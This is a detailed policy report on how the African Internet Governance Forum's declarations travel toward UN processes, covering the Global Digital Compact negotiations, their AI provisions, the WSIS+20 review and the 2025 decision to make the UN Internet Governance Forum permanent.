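# The African Internet Governance Forum and the UN: the global IGF, the WSIS+20 review and the Global Digital Compact

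## How the African forum works and how its conclusions reach the UN

The African Internet Governance Forum (AfIGF) is a yearly African meeting on internet and digital policy. Civil servants, company staff, engineers, academics, campaigners and students attend, and registration is free. Participants end each meeting with written conclusions, which in 2025 took the form of a declaration. The AfIGF takes most of its rules from a UN body, the global Internet Governance Forum (UN IGF), and neither can make binding decisions.

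After the African forum's 2025 meeting in Dar es Salaam, Talk Africa (2025), a Kenyan outlet, reported that the meeting's outcomes would serve as the continent's consolidated contribution to that year's UN IGF and would help shape the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation and AI. Governments had adopted the Compact eight months earlier, so the meeting could at most influence how they carried it out. Whether such claims hold depends on how the forum's conclusions reach the diplomats who write UN resolutions.

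### The UN forum and its mandate

Both forums go back to the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), which the UN held in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005. Governments adopted the Tunis Agenda on 18 November 2005 and, in paragraph 72, asked the UN Secretary-General to convene a "new forum for multi-stakeholder policy dialogue". In UN usage, "multi-stakeholder" means open to business, civil society, the technical community and academia as well as governments.

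Paragraph 72 gives the forum twelve tasks, using verbs such as "discuss", "facilitate", "advise" and "publish", but no power to make decisions. The most the forum can do is identify emerging issues and, "where appropriate, make recommendations". Three of the tasks concern developing countries, including one to strengthen their part in the bodies that govern the internet.

That was deliberate. According to an IGF background text, the summit envisaged a discussion forum open to everyone on equal terms, with no oversight role and no part in the day-to-day running of the internet. Participants could not negotiate a UN resolution on equal terms, because only member states can settle its wording. The UN IGF, where an engineer speaks on the same footing as a minister, instead produces reports and summaries. In 2025 its secretariat condensed the session reports into a set of "messages". The UN Department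 of Economic and Social Affairs houses this small secretariat, an advisory group appointed by the Secretary-General draws up the programme, and the money comes from outside the UN budget.

The forum also used to run on temporary mandates. It first met in Athens in late 2006 under a five-year mandate. Governments extended this for another five years in 2010, and the General Assembly added ten more on 16 December 2015, according to the IGF (2025). Each renewal gave governments a chance to change or close the forum, and gave African participants a deadline for saying what they wanted from it. In December 2025, the Assembly made the forum permanent.

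The AfIGF is one of the national and regional initiatives (NRIs), meetings that local organisers set up on the model of the UN IGF and run themselves. The UN IGF's secretariat counted 177 NRIs in mid-2025, including youth forums.

### The African forum

The AfIGF's founding is dated to either 2011, when it was formally launched, or 2012, when it first met, and both dates are right. AfIGF's *Bid to Host the African Internet Governance Forum* (2024), a call for host countries, dates the launch to 30 September 2011. That was the last day of the UN IGF in Nairobi, and IGF's *Sixth Annual Meeting of the Internet Governance Forum* (2011) includes captions of the launch workshop. The first meeting took place in Cairo from 2 to 4 October 2012.

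Organisers of five subregional forums, for west, east, central, southern and north Africa, convened the African forum with the African Union Commission, the African Union's executive body, and the UN Economic Commission for Africa (ECA, also written UNECA). African ministers for information technology had approved it in Khartoum in September 2012, according to the report of the Cairo meeting, AfIGF's *The African Internet Governance Forum* (2012). In Cairo, 229 people from 31 countries attended in person and 52 more joined remotely.

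The terms of reference that participants adopted in Cairo list getting Africa's concerns into the UN IGF among the forum's aims. They provide for a chair's or moderator's summary of each session and do not mention a joint declaration. The participants nevertheless produced 61 numbered recommendations. Some were development policy, such as opening national backbone networks to competition. Others were instructions for the UN IGF in Baku a month later, including to stress access, freedom and human rights, to "avoid the Wikileaks subject", and for Africa to speak with one voice. The draft agenda allowed ninety minutes, in closed session, for finalising the recommendations and an hour for presenting them to the plenary.

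A text made in this way carries only the authority of the people who took part. According to Media Rights Agenda's *Sixth AfIGF Adopts African Internet Governance Forum Charter in Egypt*, the 2017 charter has people take part as individuals, though they may identify with a stakeholder group. A ministry official who supports a declaration therefore does not commit a government to it.

ECA hosts the AfIGF secretariat in Addis Ababa. A ten-member volunteer advisory group, which replaced an earlier bureau of subregional conveners, prepares the programme. Under the charter, the group should include all five subregions and every stakeholder group as far as possible. The host country pays much of the cost. Under the 2024 call, a government bidding to host must already have a national forum and must pay for the venue, French and English interpretation, internet access, local transport, lunches, and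 four-star rooms for at least 75 international participants. The charter provides for the African Union Commission and ECA to fund the core budget, with a support fund for voluntary contributions.

Three smaller programmes accompany the main meeting. The Africa Youth IGF had its own day at the 2025 forum. A parliamentary track, which began in 2022, brought over 20 members of parliament from 16 countries to Dar es Salaam, according to IGF's *Parliamentarians Empowering Africa's Digital Future* (2025). The African School on Internet Governance (AfriSIG) is a training course held just before the forum. The Association for Progressive Communications, a civil society network, runs it with the African Union Commission and the research institute Research ICT Africa. The 2024 course lasted six days (AfriSIG, 2024).

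In Registry.Africa's *Africa Internet Governance Forum (AfIGF)*, Sorene Assefa, the ECA expert who coordinates the secretariat, counts 39 national forums and five subregional ones that feed into the AfIGF, so that local concerns "travel upward into regional positions and ultimately shape global conversations". Each step is voluntary, though, and no rule requires one meeting to take up another's conclusions.

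### From an African declaration to a UN text

The AfIGF's conclusions reach the UN most directly through the UN IGF. The 2024 call requires the AfIGF to take place at least three weeks before the global meeting, which leaves time to pass on its results. After the Cairo meeting, the secretariat and the chair undertook to bring the outcome to Baku, and African Union slides record two AfIGF sessions there. One heard reports on the .africa domain and on national domains, and the other heard reports from the secretariat and subregional organisers. The African Union Open Forum, a session at the UN IGF, now serves the same purpose. Digital Watch's *Open Forum #8 African Union Open Forum 2024* (2024) describes youth and parliamentary representatives reporting on that year's AfIGF, and the chair of its advisory group announcing a new charter. Members of parliament can also use the UN IGF's parliamentary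 track, and the organisers of the AfIGF's 2025 parliamentary track urged them to repeat its outcomes there.

Anyone who hears an African conclusion at the UN IGF, such as a regulator, company or donor, may act on it, but nobody has to. The legal position has shifted slightly since December 2025. According to the IGF (2026), the resolution that made the UN IGF permanent included a request from governments that its outcomes reach the relevant UN bodies and that those bodies take them into account. Because the request covers the global forum's outcomes, an AfIGF recommendation benefits only if it first gets into that forum's reports.

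ECA, the UN's regional commission for Africa, runs a second process, which has a different standing because governments adopt its results. ECA reviews how countries have carried out the WSIS commitments, and at the review in Cotonou, Benin, in May 2025, African member states adopted their own declaration. Their diplomats can cite such a declaration as a government position, although it binds neither the states nor the General Assembly. In 2024 ECA also held separate consultations on the Global Digital Compact, including an open consultation on an early draft, a session on data and another for African companies. UNECA (2024) lists these separately from the hosting of the AfIGF secretariat. The same UN office therefore serves both processes but is not required to merge them. An AfIGF conclusion enters an ECA review when a delegate or a member of ECA's staff includes it.

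On 15 December 2025, ECA took the Cotonou Declaration to UN headquarters in New York, where it held an event with Benin and other partners. The announcement, UNECA's *Africa Defines New "Implementation Agenda" for WSIS+20* (2025), presents the event as a way to promote the declaration worldwide and credits it with shaping "upcoming negotiations". The General Assembly's meeting on WSIS was due to open the next morning, which left little time to shape that meeting's resolution.

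Member states' delegations in New York write the resolution. African delegations coordinate in the African Group and, with other developing countries, in the G77 and China. They may use an AfIGF declaration, and a ministry at home may instruct them to, but they can also ignore it. People outside government had a more limited way to contribute in 2025. The two ambassadors who led the WSIS talks, from Albania and Kenya, set up a sounding board of non-governmental members from the UN IGF's advisory group and Leadership Panel. The board passed on views from civil society, companies and engineers.

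Distance makes this harder for African organisations. After the Compact's adoption, CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, warned that a new centre of coordination in New York, duplicating work in Geneva and Paris, could add to the difficulties African civil society groups face. It also warned against taking civil society's place at the UN IGF for granted. Civil society's share of participants there fell from 24% in 2023 to 12% in 2024, and CADE names the choice of host country as one factor.

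People also carry ideas between these institutions, whose participants overlap a good deal. Chengetai Masango, head of the UN IGF secretariat, spoke at the opening in Cairo in 2012 and again, online, to the African parliamentarians in 2025. Mactar Seck, who leads ECA's work on innovation and technology, spoke on that same parliamentary track and then at the UN IGF a month later. Anriette Esterhuysen, one of AfriSIG's organisers, chaired a session in Cairo and was still speaking thirteen years later. Someone who attends several of these meetings can take an argument from one to the next without any document. This may well be the most effective channel, but it is certainly the hardest to prove, because the idea arrives without a record of its origin.

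### The African Union Open Forum of June 2025

On 25 June 2025, the African Union Commission and ECA held that year's African Union Open Forum at the UN IGF in Lillestrøm, Norway. The AfIGF in Dar es Salaam had ended less than four weeks earlier, and the Open Forum was the obvious place for the AfIGF's declaration to benefit from the global forum.

The permanent secretary of Tanzania's communications ministry presented the results. The captions in IGF's *Open Forum #43 African Union Open Forum Advancing Digital Governance and Transformation* (2025) show that he went through nine challenges and then a longer list of commitments, including a mechanism to track progress through annual reports. About 35 minutes remained for speakers from the floor. Nearly all of them already worked on African digital policy, including people from AfriSIG and the Nigerian forum, and UNESCO's adviser for West Africa.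 No speaker was introduced as a negotiator in the New York talks.

Esterhuysen made the sharpest criticism of the session. Every AfIGF had produced excellent outputs, she said, "but we don't go back to them and see if we're actually implementing." She recalled joint work with the African Union in 2022 on a strategy for resilience against cyberattacks, and warned that constant new proposals get in the way of finishing the old ones. The chair of Nigeria's national forum had a related worry, and asked the organisers to write formally to the national and regional forums after each meeting with its conclusions and their part in carrying them out. The request suggests that the organisers had not been doing this consistently.

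An ECA official replied, "Everything happening in IGF, we don't have any obligation to implement it." The captions don't name him, but Digital Watch's *Open Forum #43 African Union Open Forum Advancing Digital Governance and Transformation* (2025) identifies him as Seck. He said that the global forum ends with a report and a summary, and that the African one goes further by adopting a declaration, but "it is just a commitment". He contrasted this with WSIS, which has targets and resolutions. Seck described the rules correctly, and Esterhuysen had not disputed them. Her complaint was that nobody checks whether commitments are carried out, which would require staff but no legal obligation. Closing the session, a speaker from the AfIGF secretariat at ECA thanked the Internet Society and ICANN, two organisations of the internet's technical community, as its greatest supporters, then asked for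 steadier backing, saying "We require institutional support."

Seck did offer a way to give the declaration more weight. ECA and its partners would submit it for adoption to the African Union's ministers for communication and information technology, who were to meet at the end of October or the beginning of November 2025. Once it had become a resolution, countries could work on implementing it and report back the following year. The ministers' committee was a sensible choice because its functions, as listed in the African Union's *The 5th Ordinary Session of the Specialized Technical Committee* (2023), include common African strategies and frameworks for technology policy. Adoption would have made the conference's conclusions a position of governments in time for the General Assembly's decision that December.

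The committee's sixth ordinary session opened in Libreville, Gabon, on 26 October 2026, a year later than Seck had expected and ten months after the General Assembly had finished its review. The committee normally meets every two years, according to Communications Africa's *African ministers drive digital agenda forward* (2023), but the African Union's *STC on Communication and Information Communications Technology* lists sessions in 2019, 2021 and 2023 and none in 2025. The Libreville agenda, as reported in Nigerdiaspora's *Union africaine : Libreville accueille la 6e session du Comité technique spécialisé* (2026) from an African Union press notice, covers digital identity, cybersecurity, an action plan for the African Union's AI strategy and preparations for a conference of the UN's telecommunications agency, but does not name the AfIGF declaration.

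*África demanda acelerar implementación de compromisos digitales* (Romero Rams, 2026) reported that the ministers called for faster implementation of existing continental commitments and for progress towards a single African digital market. They may have discussed the declaration in private, but there is no sign that they adopted it. Adoption in Libreville would have come too late for Seck's purpose anyway.

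The committee's new chair is Samuel Nartey George, Ghana's communications minister, according to B&FT's *Samuel Nartey George assumes chairmanship of AU communication, ICT committee* (2026). His chairmanship brings the committee closer to the AfIGF, which Ghana hosted in November of the same year. On the usual two-year schedule, the ministers' next ordinary session would be in 2028.

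## African positions in the Global Digital Compact negotiations, to September 2024

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed the Global Digital Compact in a 2021 report as an agreement among governments on shared principles for an open, free and secure digital future. Governments adopted it on 22 September 2024 at the UN's Summit of the Future. African participants had about two years to influence the text, but several of their contributions came too late, and the AfIGF's best-timed contribution did not mention the Compact.

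### Before the first draft

Guterres's technology envoy invited written contributions from anyone until 30 April 2023. Research ICT Africa responded after holding online consultations. Two co-facilitators, the ambassadors who chair UN talks and write the drafts, then led discussions by theme. Rwanda and Sweden filled these roles in 2023, and Zambia and Sweden in 2024. Having an African co-facilitator in both years gave African delegations easy access to the drafters, although co-facilitators are supposed to serve every member state.

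The main African contribution came from a meeting that ECA organised in Cape Town on 4 and 5 July 2023, with participants from 32 countries. The meeting took place two months after the call for inputs closed and nine months before the first draft. In the *Draft policy declaration on the African contribution to the global digital compact* (UNECA, 2023), participants asked for a global fund for infrastructure innovation and a common test of affordability, under which a gigabyte of mobile data would cost at most 2% of average monthly income. On AI, they wanted rules on transparency, liability and redress for automated decisions. They also wanted regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test new products without meeting every regulation.

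UNECA sent the results to the UN IGF's planners in its *Outcomes of the Regional Review Meeting* (2023) and scheduled a session on them at that year's AfIGF. The AfIGF met in Abuja from 19 to 21 September 2023, according to Media Rights Agenda's *AfIGF 2023 Adopts Recommendations for Transforming Africa's Digital Landscape* (2023). More than 3,000 people took part, over half of them online. The Compact's first draft came six months later.

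They endorsed 18 declarations and three commitments. Three of the declarations are about AI: developers should train systems on African data, governments should legislate for ethical AI, and governments should pay for African research. These requests are sensible, but they are for African institutions to carry out. The communiqué, as Nwabuko (2023) reproduced it in the Nigerian *Sundiata Post*, does not mention the Compact. A diplomat in New York could have used its point about African data, but would have found no position in it on what the UN should do.

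The AfIGF's 2022 and 2024 meetings were badly timed to affect the Compact's text. The first took place in Lilongwe, Malawi, in July 2022, before the main consultations, and the second in Addis Ababa in November 2024, two months after the Compact was adopted. The UN IGF's meeting in Addis Ababa in late 2022 offered a better opportunity because its organisers had built the programme around five themes proposed for the Compact, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *Addis Ababa IGF Messages* (2022). African participants could discuss the Compact there without travelling to another continent.

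### Negotiating the drafts

Governments began discussing an outline of the Compact in February 2024. Uganda chaired the G77 and China that year, and one of its diplomats delivered the group's response, *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2024), on 29 February. He asked for the Compact to cite WSIS as one of its foundations and pointed out that the outline had no section on internet governance. On AI, for which the outline had only a placeholder, the group wanted a leading role for the UN, equal participation by all countries, and help with skills and technology for developing countries. It also wanted the UN to track whether that help, including finance, arrived.

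The group also speaks for about eighty countries outside Africa, including China, so its requests are not purely African. Its statements are still the clearest public record of what African governments jointly asked for while the text was under negotiation.

The co-facilitators published the first version, the zero draft, at the beginning of April. According to CADE's *Zero Draft for the Global Digital Compact made available*, the 13-page draft already proposed an international scientific panel on AI, an annual global dialogue on AI governance and a new office in the UN Secretariat. From then on, African comments on these bodies were responses to the co-facilitators' proposals.

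ECA and Research ICT Africa held an online consultation on the draft on 7 May. The next day, Mactar Seck of ECA presented the results at a data workshop that ECA had organised with the co-facilitators. This consultation had the most direct access to the drafters at a useful time of any in Africa, but they had only a week to act on the results before Revision 1 came out on 15 May. According to UNECA's *ECA and Research ICT Africa (RIA) hosted Regional Open Consultation* (2024), participants asked for funding for connectivity, including community-run networks, and for a role for national and regional IGFs in following up the Compact. They made no specific request about the AI panel or dialogue.

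The G77 welcomed Revision 1 on 16 May. Its speaker thanked the co-facilitators for cutting the text back to 13 pages from over 70, a length presumably due to delegations' amendments. The speaker also said the co-facilitators had tried to include several of the group's main points. This statement is better evidence of influence than exists for any African meeting, but it did not identify those points.

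In July the co-facilitators put Revision 3 under a "silence procedure", meaning that the text would stand unless a government objected by 16 July. Some governments did. CIPESA, a digital rights organisation based in Uganda, complained in its *Joint Statement* (2024) that the co-facilitators had not published Revision 3, although they had published earlier versions, and raised concerns about human rights in the text. On 29 July, UNECA (2024) reported on a consultation with African companies about Revision 1, but by then the negotiators had reached at least Revision 3. Governments settled the remaining disputes in August and September.

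### The African Union's two texts

African ministers had planned to give their negotiators a common position in time for the UN negotiations. In November 2023 they asked the African Union Commission to write an African Digital Compact and to call a special session in early 2024 to approve it. The session met from 11 to 13 June, more than two months after the zero draft. Ministers endorsed the African Digital Compact and a Continental AI Strategy, and the African Union's *African Ministers Adopt Landmark Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy, African Digital Compact* (2024) presents both as Africa's contribution to the UN Compact. CGTN's *African Union approves AI strategy, digital compact to boost continent's advancement* (2024) reported that the African Union's Executive Council, made up of ministers, approved them on 18 July. This was two days after the deadline for objecting to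 Revision 3.

The African Union's *African Digital Compact* (2024) includes an appendix advising African countries on the "forthcoming" UN negotiations, which were already in their fourth month when the compact was approved. Delegations may have worked from earlier drafts. An African Union official presented one at ECA's May consultation and hoped that more of it would enter the UN text, while participants there asked the Commission for guidance on how to negotiate. The approved version could still have helped in the remaining two months, but at that stage diplomats mostly argue over the passages still in dispute.

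Most of the African Digital Compact is a programme for Africa itself. On infrastructure, it covers broadband, data centres and 5G, and repeats an earlier African Union target that by 2030 everyone should have a connection of at least 6 megabits per second, at no more than one US cent per megabyte, on a device made in Africa and costing no more than $100. Governments are to pass data protection laws, set up independent authorities to enforce them and agree rules for moving data across borders. The skills chapter ranges from school curricula to retraining people whose jobs automation threatens, and includes policies to keep African experts on the continent.

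The AI chapter recommends national strategies, regulation in proportion to risk, oversight bodies, shared African datasets and support for start-ups. It has little on international governance. It recommends that African states "actively participate" in discussions on global AI governance, but it proposes no UN panel, dialogue or fund and gives negotiators no guidance on whether to defend the panel in the zero draft.

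The Continental AI Strategy goes into more detail, calling for Africans to build their own infrastructure, talent and datasets, and to apply AI in farming, health and education while protecting people from its risks. A minister at the June session added that work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, should take African needs into account. The strategy is to be implemented from 2025 to 2030, and AfriSIG participants assessed its progress in 2026. In the 2024 negotiations, the strategy was useful mainly as a list of what African governments would need help paying for.

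The African Digital Compact is also weakest on funding. Digital Watch's *African priorities for the Global Digital Compact* records a later webinar in which Moctar Yedaly of the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which supports cybersecurity training, criticised past and present continental strategies for lacking concrete plans and African funding.

The AfIGF has a surprisingly small place in these African positions. The African Digital Compact recommends establishing "multi-stakeholder processes" at continental level so that Africans can form common positions on internet policy, but the passage does not mention the AfIGF, which had met for that purpose since 2012. The compact also proposes a new African Digital Cooperation Forum. There was at least a personal connection, since according to AfriSIG, Abdul-Hakeem Ajijola, a Nigerian cybersecurity expert who teaches there, co-wrote the compact.

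### The AI provisions

The UN Compact's best-known AI provision is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which is to assess the technology's risks, opportunities and effects. Governments promised the panel "balanced geographical representation", which meets the G77's request for equal participation, at least in its wording, but they left its size and membership to a later resolution. The panel was not an African idea. Neither the AI chapters of the Cape Town declaration nor the AI chapter of the African Digital Compact proposes one, although the G77 had hoped that the text would draw on recommendations from the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts appointed by Guterres.

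The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to governments and other stakeholders, gives African governments a place to speak, but it is weaker than the version in the zero draft. The adopted text no longer requires the dialogue to be annual and places it in the margins of existing UN meetings. The G77 had also wanted the UN to lead on AI governance. The Compact instead gives the UN an "important role" in shaping and supporting it, which leaves other groups of countries free to write their own rules.

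African participants did well on capacity-building. The Compact provides for training, access to open models and computing power, and cooperation on representative datasets. These provisions match long-standing African requests, including the call for African data in the AfIGF's 2023 communiqué. This does not prove African influence, because the G77 and many individual governments wanted the same things. The Compact also includes technology transfer, but "on mutually agreed terms", the usual UN formula, which means that no company or country has to transfer technology.

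The African side gained least on financing. Governments asked the Secretary-General to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" for AI capacity-building, taking into account the advisory body's proposal for a global fund on AI, but they did not create a fund or promise an amount. The Compact also did not create the infrastructure fund proposed in Cape Town, though it commits governments to developing new ways of paying for connectivity. The gains on training and computing power therefore depend on donors.

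The Compact contains a general commitment to transparency, accountability and human oversight of AI, but not the liability rules that Cape Town participants wanted. Such rules would have had little force in a non-binding agreement. African parliaments can still write them into national law, as the African Union encourages in its texts.

### New machinery or old

Many people who attend internet governance meetings cared less about these provisions than about where the UN would discuss them. In May 2023 Guterres had proposed an annual Digital Cooperation Forum to follow up on the Compact. Critics saw it as a rival to the UN IGF, and the co-facilitators left it out of the zero draft. The new office in the Secretariat remained, as did the worry that governments in New York would take over the UN IGF's subjects.

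African participants mostly shared the worry that digital governance was being split among too many forums. The Cape Town declaration describes the division of work among WSIS, the UN IGF, the Compact and other processes as a form of fragmentation in itself. The G77 wanted follow-up to build on existing mechanisms. Participants in the May 2024 consultation proposed making the UN IGF the main place for open discussion of the Compact. Its results would go to a strengthened UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development, an intergovernmental body that could take decisions. One practical reason for this caution is that every additional forum requires staff, travel money and expertise, which small African delegations are short of.

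The case for new UN institutions was strongest on AI. The WSIS texts date from 2003 and 2005, and the UN IGF had no standing body of scientists and could not commit governments to anything. Even with some duplication, a new UN forum was better for Africa than relying on initiatives outside the UN that excluded many countries. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the High-level Advisory Body counted 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that belonged to none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. This argument does not extend to connectivity or internet governance, where the UN already had forums and mainly lacked money and follow-up.

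The adopted text roughly follows that division. It creates new bodies for AI and recognises the UN IGF as the primary multistakeholder platform for internet governance issues, a narrower role than discussing the whole Compact. Governments also committed to building on WSIS processes, including the UN IGF and its national and regional forums, when implementing the Compact. That gave the AfIGF a possible part in implementation, but no duties or budget. On the new office, governments only asked the Secretary-General for a proposal. They left the relationship between the Compact and WSIS to the 2025 review, which aligned the two in resolution 80/173.

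In May 2025, at a workshop held just before the AfIGF in Dar es Salaam, African participants were still warning against duplication. *Reflections From the WSIS+20 Africa Regional Stakeholder Workshop* (Nalwoga and Ainembabazi, 2025) records the participants' call for a stronger African position on the Compact. The Compact's wording was already fixed by then, so later AfIGF claims of "shaping" it can refer only to its implementation or to the high-level review planned for the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027.

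## The WSIS+20 review and the decision to make the UN forum permanent, 2024 to 2025

On 17 December 2025, the UN General Assembly ended WSIS+20, its twenty-year review of WSIS, and made the UN IGF permanent. UNECA's *UN General Assembly adopts historic outcome on global internet governance* (2025), published the same day, states that the outcome "fully integrates African priorities" from the Cotonou Declaration and the 2025 AfIGF Declaration. Of the three declarations African meetings had adopted on these subjects since October 2024, only the AfIGF's included a request for a permanent forum.

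### Three African declarations

Representatives of 37 African states adopted the Dar es Salaam WSIS Declaration on 11 October 2024, at UNECA's annual WSIS review. The 150 participants included companies, members of parliament and civil society groups, but the governments' representatives issued the text in their own name. UNECA's *Dar es Salaam Declaration on the African 20-Year Review* (2024) urges African countries to regulate AI, avert its risks and build the infrastructure it needs. It also lists projects to speed up, including an AI research centre in Congo and the African Union's Continental AI Strategy.

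They mentioned the UN IGF once, in the preamble, as one of the processes for coordinating with the Global Digital Compact. They made no request about its future, although its mandate had little more than a year left.

African member states adopted the more detailed Cotonou Declaration on 16 May 2025, at ECA's regional WSIS+20 review. Winnie Kamau of Talk Africa published it in full. On AI, the governments promised national strategies, regulatory sandboxes and training for the policymakers, regulators and lawyers who would oversee the technology. They also promised to add machine learning and large language models to national curricula. They set separate 2030 targets for "leading" and "emerging" countries, without naming the countries in either group. Leading countries should have working AI research hubs and halve the average cost of a gigabyte of mobile data, while emerging countries should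 cut that cost by 30%.

The governments in Cotonou called for the "continuation throughout the next decade" of the UN IGF and the rest of the WSIS process. This would have given the forum another ten-year term, like the one agreed in 2015. UNECA's *WSIS+20 Africa Review in Cotonou backs continued push for inclusive digital development* (2025) describes the request in the same way.

The AfIGF met in Dar es Salaam two weeks later, and participants adopted the 2025 AfIGF Declaration on 31 May. The Tanzanian hosts counted 1,097 participants, most of them online, from 67 countries, 49 of them African. Unlike the Cotonou text, the declaration is not a government position. According to the IGF, it is on the AfIGF's website, but the full text is hard to find. The best substitute is the transcript of a session at the UN IGF in June, where the permanent secretary of Tanzania's communications ministry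 described the declaration.

He listed nine challenges: connectivity, the troubled African internet registry AFRINIC, digital exclusion, inconsistent regulation, skills, cybersecurity, poor coordination, scarce local content and unreliable electricity. He then read out nine numbered commitments, including ones on digital public infrastructure and African-language content, and a dozen unnumbered ones. On AI, participants committed to harmonising regulation across the continent, testing rules in sandboxes open to all stakeholder groups, and teaching AI in schools and universities.

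The organisers had hoped for more on AI. In its programme, the AfIGF (2025) listed three expected results of the main AI session: draft African principles for AI governance, a proposal for a Pan-African AI Governance Coordination Mechanism to deal with the OECD and UN bodies, and a choice of priority areas for training and innovation hubs. The session lasted an hour, which left little time to draft principles. The permanent secretary mentioned neither the principles nor the mechanism.

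AfIGF participants went further on the UN IGF than the governments in Cotonou, which had requested ten more years for the forum. The participants looked forward to the review making it a "permanent United Nations entity with secure and sustainable funding". ECA did not yet share this position. Minutes before the permanent secretary spoke, Mactar Seck of ECA had described the African request as ten more years, according to the IGF captions. The captions are imperfect, but the figure matches the request made in Cotonou.

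*The opportunity for Africa to take a leadership role* (Hickok, Esterhuysen and Nalwoga, 2025) blurs these differences by saying that the Dar es Salaam and Cotonou declarations both call for strengthening the UN IGF. In Cotonou, governments asked only for the forum to continue. The 2024 Dar es Salaam text, if that is the one the paper refers to, contains no request about the forum.

### The dispute over the forum's mandate

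Governments had to choose between renewing the forum for another fixed term and making it permanent. With a permanent mandate, staff and host countries can plan beyond the next deadline, and supporters do not have to campaign for years for an extension.

African governments did not jointly call for a permanent UN IGF at the UN's preparatory meeting on 30 May 2025, the day before AfIGF participants adopted their declaration. According to Hickok and colleagues, Uganda, South Africa and Morocco spoke in support of the G77's call for digital sovereignty and technology transfer and wanted the Compact aligned with WSIS, but "stopped short of unanimously advocating" for renewing, strengthening and making permanent the UN IGF. The account does not separate their statements, so one or two of them may have supported permanence. The AfIGF's participants evidently saw a wider problem, because their nine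 challenges included the lack of a defined African common position on digital governance.

African groups outside government took clearer positions. In its October comments on the draft resolution, Research ICT Africa (2025) welcomed making the UN IGF permanent, arguing that the forum gives developing countries, civil society and young people a voice they often lack in talks between governments. It also wanted stronger national, regional and youth forums, and better coordination between the UN IGF and UN work on AI, cybersecurity and data. The West African forum, one of the AfIGF's subregional counterparts, also supported a permanent UN IGF with a stronger secretariat. CADE's *West Africa IGF urges stronger regional connectivity, digital rights safeguards* reports that the forum also asked for AI tools and datasets suited to the region's languages, farming, health and education.

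The African Telecommunications Union, an intergovernmental body, had a different priority. Its *Inputs on the WSIS+20 Zero Draft* asked for permanence and sustainable funding for the WSIS Forum, an annual meeting in Geneva led by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency. It did not mention the UN IGF. This is unsurprising, since telecoms ministries and regulators already work through the ITU, but it meant that negotiators in New York were hearing about two different forums from Africa.

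Making the UN IGF permanent had broad support outside Africa. At the high-level meeting in December, Japan supported it, while Venezuela, speaking for a group of states, voiced concerns about the WSIS mandate and the UN IGF, according to the United Nations. The positions of the largest powers had less to do with the forum itself. Hickok and colleagues describe the United States resisting language on climate, the Sustainable Development Goals and diversity at an earlier session of the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development. This resistance threatened the review's development content, which mattered a great deal to African governments. UNECA's *Tanzania hosts continental push for inclusive internet governance* (2025) reports that the EU's representative at the AfIGF spoke about investment in fibre and satellites and about rights-based digital spaces, but it records no EU statement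 on the mandate.

The ambassadors of Kenya and Albania, Ekitela Lokaale and Suela Janina, led the negotiations as co-facilitators. The ITU circulated their first full text, the *Zero Draft of the WSIS+20 Outcome Document* (2025), on 2 September. It already contained the decision to make the UN IGF permanent. That decision stayed in the text, and later changes concerned its terms.

The main issue was money, which had until then come from donors. In the Zero Draft, the co-facilitators only invited the Secretary-General to make proposals on future funding. The final text provides for "appropriate staffing and resources, in accordance with United Nations budgetary procedures". It also invites the Secretary-General to submit a proposal for sustainable funding during the Assembly's eightieth session, which ran until September 2026. This is an improvement, but the reference to budgetary procedures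 leaves governments to decide later on the amount and the mix of regular UN money and donations.

Governments also disagreed about their own place in the forum. The Tunis Agenda of 2005 contains a promise of "enhanced cooperation", meaning a way for governments to deal with international internet policy on an equal footing with one another. According to CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document*, some states wanted a governmental segment at the UN IGF, in some cases to keep that promise. Others feared it would weaken the multistakeholder model, even though members of parliament already have their own track there.

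The Zero Draft did not include a governmental segment. In the final text, governments call on the forum to work on "a dialogue among Governments with the participation of all stakeholders", so ministers can expect a session of their own that other stakeholders can join. The final text omits the Zero Draft's sentence rejecting "state-controlled or fragmented Internet architectures", presumably because some governments objected to it.

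### Resolution 80/173

In the last weeks of the talks, the co-facilitators gave UN General Assembly members four revisions of the text, on 7 November and 3, 11 and 13 December. Afnic, the registry for French domain names, reports that delegations challenged several dozen paragraphs and still disagreed after the fourth revision. The President of the General Assembly then stepped in, and governments adopted the text by consensus.

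Nigeria brought what AfICTA (2025), an alliance of African technology businesses, called the continent's first truly multistakeholder delegation to the General Assembly. The alliance praised the delegation in a speech on 17 December, after negotiations on the text had ended.

The UN General Assembly adopted the *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025) on 17 December. The resolution bears that date, and Ermert, in *Internet Governance*, reported that governments adopted it that Wednesday afternoon. Some reports date the adoption to 16 December, when the two-day high-level meeting opened.

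Paragraph 99 of the outcome makes the UN IGF permanent, so its mandate does not expire in 2035. Paragraph 127 asks the Assembly to review WSIS as a whole that year, and governments could use the review to propose changes to the forum's mandate. A second confusion comes from ECA's announcement, which quotes Seck as saying that the outcome extends the mandate of WSIS and the UN IGF "for the next ten years (until 2035)" and also makes the UN IGF permanent. Kamau's *U.N. General Assembly Adopts WSIS+20; ICANN Highlights the Role of Collaboration* repeats both statements.

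The resolution's paragraphs on AI mostly concern training and access. Governments encourage partnerships to give people open AI models, training data and computing power. They also call on a UN working group on AI to map the UN's existing training programmes and fill the gaps, including through research programmes and a fellowship for government officials. In the Zero Draft, the co-facilitators had asked the Secretary-General to set up the fellowship and a research programme directly. CADE reports that some governments valued these plans while others feared duplication. The fellowship is the most concrete AI provision for African ministries, but the resolution does not specify a number of places or a budget.

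The wording on the UN's new AI institutions became weaker during the talks. The Zero Draft welcomed the work to set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI "with balanced geographic representation". In the resolution, governments only "note" that work, and the phrase about representation is gone. African governments lost little in practice because the Compact contains the same promise, but they gained nothing new on the panel.

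The resolution reaffirms the role of the UN's regional commissions, including ECA, in carrying out WSIS commitments and calls on them to expand technical assistance, which ECA's announcement describes as a "direct mandate". The Zero Draft had also called for "adequate resources" for this work, but the final text does not, so ECA has more to do without any promise of additional money.

Governments ask a group of UN agencies to prepare a 2026 joint road map for the Compact and WSIS, so that the two processes do not duplicate each other. The Assembly's review of the Compact in 2027 will also draw on contributions from the UN IGF, which gives the AfIGF another indirect way to contribute.

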